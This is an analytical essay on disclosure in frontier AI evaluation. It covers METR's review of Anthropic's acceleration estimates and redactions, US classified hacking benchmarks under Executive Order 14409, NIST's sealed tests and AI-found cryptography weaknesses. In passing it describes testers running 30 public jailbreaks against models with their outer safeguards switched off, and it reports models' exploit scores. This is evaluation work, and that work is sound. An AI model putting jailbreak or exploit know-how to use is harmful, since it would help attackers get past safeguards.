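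In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August report had therefore understated the acceleration, but not necessarily the present danger. A company can accelerate quickly while its current models are still fairly safe, and a warning threshold is useful only if people learn during that time that it has been crossed.

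### How METR measured the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

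The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9. For unreleased models, METR could use, instead of a release date, the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

| Basis | Acceleration |
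|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval around 1.9 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption can move the result anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

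Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with its Mythos model, and then kept improving at the old rate. The scores of the newer, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened its summary by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That wording omits the limit to well-specified tasks and the word "likely".

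### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

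One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated a roughly 12-fold effect on their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a 12-fold effect on individual work can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In the policy's example, if computing power still triples, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to improve 27-fold (81 / 3). That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

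Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight:

research progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of research progress takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra then raises the figure to about 10, because researchers have already found the easier improvements and AI has to keep adding labour to maintain the faster rate.

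Cotra's result is close to the employees' 12, but the match only weakly supports either number, because she calls her figure very uncertain and the employees voted with emoji. The calculation shows why a company's claim about "productivity" should never go in the same column as a claim about the rate of progress.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it said Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

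The reason is plausible. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes training compute in each domain and metrics on the main stages of training. A rival could use those figures to decide where to use its own computing power. If faster AI development is dangerous, helping several companies accelerate at once would increase the risk. But the figures are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have a reason to withhold them even if publishing them were safe. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

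Anthropic (2025) set a slightly more demanding test in an earlier pilot report, saying it withheld commercially sensitive information only where the public benefit didn't justify disclosure. The current policy asks outside reviewers to judge that balance. In November, according to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

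The redactions make some of the main findings harder to check than others. An outsider can follow the argument for 1.9, because METR published the analysis of AECI scores. The step from 1.9 to "about 2" and the 80 percent share are much harder to check, because METR also used evidence that Anthropic withheld. The forecast is the hardest to check. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

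A count of redactions is a poor measure of openness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic and three other companies, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had no redactions at all, but its authors had seen only the internal version of the August report. METR (2026) also summarised a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The arrangements for three of METR's autumn documents were quite different:

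| Document | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Mythos 5.2 summary, 9 November | The model, through its ordinary programming interface, and some company information | Could review and edit it before METR approved the final text |

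METR had the most access for the document with the most redactions. A company could easily avoid redactions by showing reviewers nothing sensitive.

The dates in the table can also mislead. The Mythos summary came out last, but it gives METR's observations from 23 September, before METR had finished the larger assessment. METR says this and refers readers to the assessment, where the same version of the model appears as "Model 3 Early". A reader who searched the assessment for "Mythos 5.2" might not realise that it covers that model.

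### What an outside reader adds

METR's most useful contribution in November was to compare the public and private versions of the August report. Hundreds of employees could have made the same comparison but had no duty to publish it. METR could also say which of its findings depended on hidden evidence. A reader who trusts METR can therefore give more weight to its conclusion that progress has roughly doubled than to a similar claim from Anthropic, which has commercial and regulatory reasons to care how the number looks.

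That trust has limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, so METR couldn't be sure it had seen everything relevant. For this assessment, METR worked from records and interviews and did not run tests on unreleased models. The team also wasn't unanimous. Brinsa writes that "most" of it favoured a figure of about two, but a count of the staff on each side would have been more informative. METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access, even when it takes no money from them.

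A second reviewer with the same access would help, especially if the two wrote down their estimates before comparing them. If one said 1.9 and the other 1.2, the public would learn, without seeing the hidden evidence, that it was ambiguous. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let elected officials read the material even if the company refused to share it, though most would need expert help to interpret it.

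### Observed or expected

In early November, Cotra noted that Anthropic had told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

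The policy allows this because the threshold requires Anthropic only to "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations is sensible because security measures take time to build, and a company that waited until it had measured a doubling would start them late. But since expectations count, "not yet by a factor of 2" could not have shown in August that Anthropic was below its threshold, because that phrase covers only what the company had observed.

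Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's figures support that view but don't prove it. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy calls for comparing it with both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If that fastest rate was 25 percent higher than METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5 when measured against it (1.9 / 1.25).

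Anthropic and Cotra therefore agree that the company has met the threshold, but appear to disagree about what has already happened. A headline that said only "Anthropic meets threshold" would hide this disagreement. Readers need to know whether the claim is about observed or expected progress. They can check observed progress now by looking at the scores and the baseline, but they can test an expectation only against later results, and only if the company says what it expects and by when. For example, Anthropic could say there is an 80 percent chance that progress between October 2026 and October 2027 will be at least twice the baseline rate.

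The difference could also affect outside review, which is compulsory when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no current model is "highly capable" and that its next heavily redacted report does not require outside review. It could equally argue the opposite, since the policy says that the threshold is meant to define highly capable models. Another part of the policy avoids this ambiguity. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has developed "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so.

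The simplest fix is for Anthropic to label each announcement that it has met a threshold "observed" or "expected", and to list the duties that have started as a result.

### Whether an annex would have helped

METR's review appeared 83 days after the August report. A separate factual annex could have exposed the understatement the day the report came out if it had included the figures behind METR's 1.97, because anyone could then have repeated the calculation and questioned the words "not yet" in the report. If Anthropic had redacted those figures from the annex as well, the public would have learned no more than it did.

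Anthropic let METR include scores for unreleased models in its November assessment, so such scores are apparently safe to publish, and Anthropic could probably give them in future risk reports too. For each internal model, an annex could list the date most employees got access, the AECI score and the test conditions. It could also give the current estimate of acceleration, with its range and the previous value. Mowshowitz cites earlier estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from two of Anthropic's system cards. Because these figures are in different documents, a reader can't easily tell whether they measure the same thing as METR's 1.9 or how much of the rise reflects real progress.

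An annex would have made the understatement riskier for the people who wrote the August report, because readers could have compared the sentence with the number. It would not have prevented the understatement by itself, since they already had the figures. Where a figure is too sensitive to print, the company could publish the range and let an outside reviewer confirm that the public sentence matches it before the report comes out. Under the current policy, reviewers get a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the public may read the company's version before the reviewers' comments. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's own review.

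## US government testing, from public evaluations to classified benchmarks

Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read. US officials likewise decide how much to publish about the government's own tests of frontier models, and since June 2026 they have published less. They have moved tests of hacking ability into a classified process and have not published the rules for reviewing new models. That June, the heads of US and allied cyber agencies told the public that AI would transform hacking within months.

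### CAISI before the order

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and leading AI companies voluntarily gave it details of their models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

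CAISI published tests of older DeepSeek models in September 2025 and of V4 Pro in May 2026, but the confidential part of its work was probably much larger. NIST's 5 May release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations under agreements with developers. Some were of advanced models that the companies still hadn't released.

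The release doesn't list the 40 evaluations, so outsiders can't tell which models CAISI tested or what it found. A developer has good reason to keep a model secret before its release, but little reason afterward. CAISI could then publish at least the model's name, the dates of the tests and the subjects they covered.

Companies often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers measure what a model could do when it didn't refuse. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. The government was therefore already testing models in confidence when Trump made secrecy the formal rule for hacking alone.

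### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' advanced hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though the officials had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

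The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as coming before public release, which may be later.

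The order rules out any mandatory licence, so participation is formally voluntary. But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. After that, other developers may not regard a government request as optional.

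The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be secret. It also allows officials to share test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials therefore could have published more than they did.

### The halt and the withheld framework

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's job to a new group, so rivalry between agencies may also have contributed to the pause.

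Concern about misuse is a better reason to withhold some findings than to withhold all of them, because some findings, such as a model's score on high school mathematics, are of little use to an attacker.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had an important role and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which left officials to decide how much to publish.

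Officials had the framework ready by early August and discussed it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House didn't plan to publish it. Researchers, allied governments and companies that weren't invited would have to guess what was in it. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

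In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping voluntary rules secret is awkward because a company can't sensibly decide whether to follow rules it hasn't read, and a hospital or bank can't ask whether its AI supplier follows them.

A column in Semafor treated the secrecy as less of a concern, though it noted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. It suggested that the government had little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a reasonable case for hiding test results, but a weaker one for hiding the procedure, such as how the government protects a company's model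 and who else gets to use it.

When the Associated Press story came out on 8 November, CAISI had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports had stopped. Two former officials said CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that some critics feared this would soften CAISI's findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more money and influence. Outsiders are unlikely to notice softened findings if CAISI doesn't publish its results.

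### What CAISI still published

CAISI published at least one assessment after the reported halt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page report on a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its title page is dated 8 July, but NIST's summary page, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives the release date as 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story.

CAISI also kept working on guidance for testers. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much help from AI improves what people can do. An earlier NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covered tests that a computer can mark.

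No known official statement reconciles these publications with the halt. Officials may have paused reports on leading American models but allowed reports on Chinese ones. Budd's letter, which relied heavily on the DeepSeek reports, may have led to an exception. Or the pause may have become complete only after 17 July, which would fit the questions from Congress in August.

The distinction between American and Chinese models fits the evidence best. Semafor cites a Politico report that the White House's vetting would focus on top American models. In late November, CAISI's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed assessing "adversary" systems as one of its tasks. The page's news section featured the GLM-5.2 report, which suggests that no newer assessment had appeared there. The guidance is consistent with this explanation,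 because advice on running a test needn't reveal any model's results.

But the GLM-5.2 report also includes scores for American models, as comparisons. These are some of them, in percent:

| Test | Test public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive Diamond) | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
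| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI ran these tests on the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, though the models could still refuse. The scores therefore come from versions the public can't use. Officials released the scores in July to compare with those of a Chinese model, so they can't have thought the scores themselves were very dangerous.

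### Questions, methods, scores and thresholds

Whether secrecy makes sense depends on what officials are hiding:

| Part of the test | Reason to hide it | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Some could teach an attacker, and developers could train on any of them | Outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair |
| Methods | A full account of how testers got past refusals could serve as instructions | Nobody can repeat the test or see how hard the testers tried |
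| Scores | Attackers could choose the most capable model, and rivals could learn about unreleased ones | Buyers and researchers can't compare models |
| Threshold | Developers could tune a model to fall just below it | Outsiders can't tell which models count or object to the choice |

Hiding the questions is the easiest kind of secrecy to justify, because a model that has trained on them can score higher without being more capable. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of problems it hasn't seen. If 30 of the 100 problems on a test were in its training data, and it gets all 30 right and 60 percent of the other 70, it scores 72 instead of 60.

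Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private PortBench, which the model couldn't have trained on, it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Readers have to trust that PortBench is a fair test, but CAISI at least published a description of it, the scoring rule and each model's margin of error.

Methods are easier than questions to split into public and secret parts. A tester can publish the number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards without publishing the prompts. CAISI reported that it tried 30 public "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) on its private set of malicious hacking requests, then used the most effective one for each model. This shows how hard the testers tried to get past the refusals without telling readers how to do it.

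According to CAISI's two-sentence description, its biology test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, but some of its answers may have been wrong. An official who saw only the score could easily miss this limitation.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data. The comparison works for some AI scores, such as how well a model resists being hijacked by a malicious email. It works less well for hacking ability, because a crash-test result doesn't help anyone cause a crash, while a hacking score could help a criminal choose a model.

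The US government made an odd choice about which hacking scores to publish. The report it released was on GLM-5.2, which probably had the strongest hacking ability of any downloadable model when it came out, and developers can't cut off attackers who use a downloaded model. The report also disclosed that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests of developing exploits. Publication was still defensible, since attackers could test the model themselves and defenders needed the warning. The same reasoning applies at least as well to closed models after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute had already published hacking results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so keeping similar American results secret would protect little.

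A complete file on the abilities of unreleased models would help rivals and foreign spies, so leaks are as serious a risk here as with the EU's Model Reports. The order calls for protections against leaks and misuse by insiders, but outsiders can't judge those protections while the framework is secret.

The choice of threshold can decide which models qualify. On the scores above, a threshold of 50 on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview, while a threshold of 60 on CTF-Archive Diamond would also cover GPT-5.5. Neither threshold is known to be the government's, but the example shows why an outside expert would want to see the real one.

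Hiding the threshold from developers may not work for long either, because the framework lets them ask whether a model is covered. A developer that asked about several versions could work out roughly where the threshold is, while smaller companies and researchers would still not know. Officials could publish the threshold in words, for example "can break into a defended company network without human help", and keep the test behind it secret.

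### NIST's sealed tests

NIST has a separate programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), that keeps test material secret and publishes the results. NIST announced it on 27 July, ten days after the GLM-5.2 report came out. An organisation gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data.

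In the programme's overview, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard with each model's name, the dataset, the task, the scoring method, the score and its uncertainty. These are most of the fields a reference baseline would need for a test result. Developers can't train on the data, and they all face the same test. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that is not classified.

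AITE is still small, and it doesn't test for threats to national security. It started with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). NIST hopes to add hundreds of tasks, but warns that performance on the first few may not carry over to others.

The same arrangement could work for tests of hacking ability. The NSA could supply sealed tasks, and a cleared team could run them. After a model's release, the government could publish the model's name, the test date and a broad result such as "comparable to a professional". Cleared experts from outside the government could check a sample of the tasks, and the NSA could publish old tasks once they were no longer useful to attackers.

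This would still require some trust. Developers could submit one version after another and learn what raises their scores, so NIST would need to limit the number of attempts. Because AITE is voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to participate. But NIST plans to include open-source models, which it can test without the developer's help.

### Public forecasts without public measurements

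Officials were open about their forecasts while they were restricting test results. On 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

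The agencies gave no probability for their forecast and didn't make clear what has to happen within months. CyberScoop took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of the leading models would become broadly available within the year. That reading is plausible, but the statement doesn't include that deadline. Another reader could argue that the forecast had already come true in May, when Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a model had completed two simulated network attacks.

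A version that people could score might read, "There is an 80 percent chance that by 31 December 2026 a downloadable model will complete both of those attacks in at least three of ten attempts." The agencies had some excuse for being vague, because they wanted executives to act. Their advice to install security updates faster and disconnect old systems is sound whether the deadline is three or 12 months away. But a company deciding whether to replace an expensive control system this year would need a more precise forecast.

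The *Annual Threat Assessment*, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March, is more cautious about AI but no easier to check. It calls China the most capable competitor and states that China aims to overtake the United States as the global leader by 2030. The AI section names no model, gives no test results and uses none of Directive 203's terms for likelihood. It notes that AI could influence cyber operations, but the section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI.

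The same document shows that the agencies can publish a measurement with a forecast. They project that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Readers can see the starting point and check the growth in later editions. For AI, the foreword offers only to give policymakers more information "in a classified setting".

The warning that AI would transform hacking within months came three months after an assessment whose cyber section left out AI. New models may have justified the change, but a public series of test results would have let readers see what was new.

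This is roughly the reverse of the Factbook's pattern, in which the CIA mostly published counts and withheld judgements. In 2026 the judgements were public, but the measurements that would decide which models the government reviewed were secret. The classified benchmarks can't have been the basis for the March assessment, and were probably too new to have influenced the June statement. But the new arrangement makes it harder for outside experts to form their own judgements, because they can't derive the underlying counts from a published judgement.

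### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December, officials and AI companies announced that dangerous research results existed but withheld the methods. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) detailed two new attacks on encryption methods, neither of which affected any system in everyday use.

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed later findings that did affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the findings did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning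 Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA didn't specify which systems were affected.

"Immediate and widespread" could mean that the discoveries posed an immediate threat to a few important targets, or that they would threaten everyone in a year's time. Readers could not tell which the officials meant, if either.

The timing added to the confusion, because two days earlier Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, but someone who followed both stories could have concluded that AI had broken the very encryption the NSA was recommending. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and cybersecurity stocks rose sharply.

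In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that a major computer upgrade costs more when it is done in a panic. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. That preference is reasonable because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so people may suspect that it has its own reasons for keeping quiet about a weakness.

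On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the attack announced that Monday. The companies had restricted access to the findings and wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

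Most of the new information seems harmless, and publishing it three days earlier would probably have prevented some of the confusion. People needed to know that the recommended replacement was still sound, and they could have learned that without learning how to attack the old systems.

The companies had a strong case for withholding the methods. A code fix can't remove a mathematical weakness, so users have to move to different encryption, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Until most important systems have moved, publishing a method would probably help attackers more than defenders.

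The case for withholding the discovery dates is weaker, because outsiders need them to judge how long the government waited before warning the public. If the dates would reveal too much about unreleased models now, the companies could give a sealed, dated record to independent cryptographers and agree on when to open it.

The existence of the weaknesses is a finding, but the companies' assurance that they "aren't an immediate threat to the public" is an estimate. It depends partly on how soon somebody else could find and use the weaknesses, and the statement gives no probability for that. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests a third could too, though it is unclear from the statement whether the two found the same ones.
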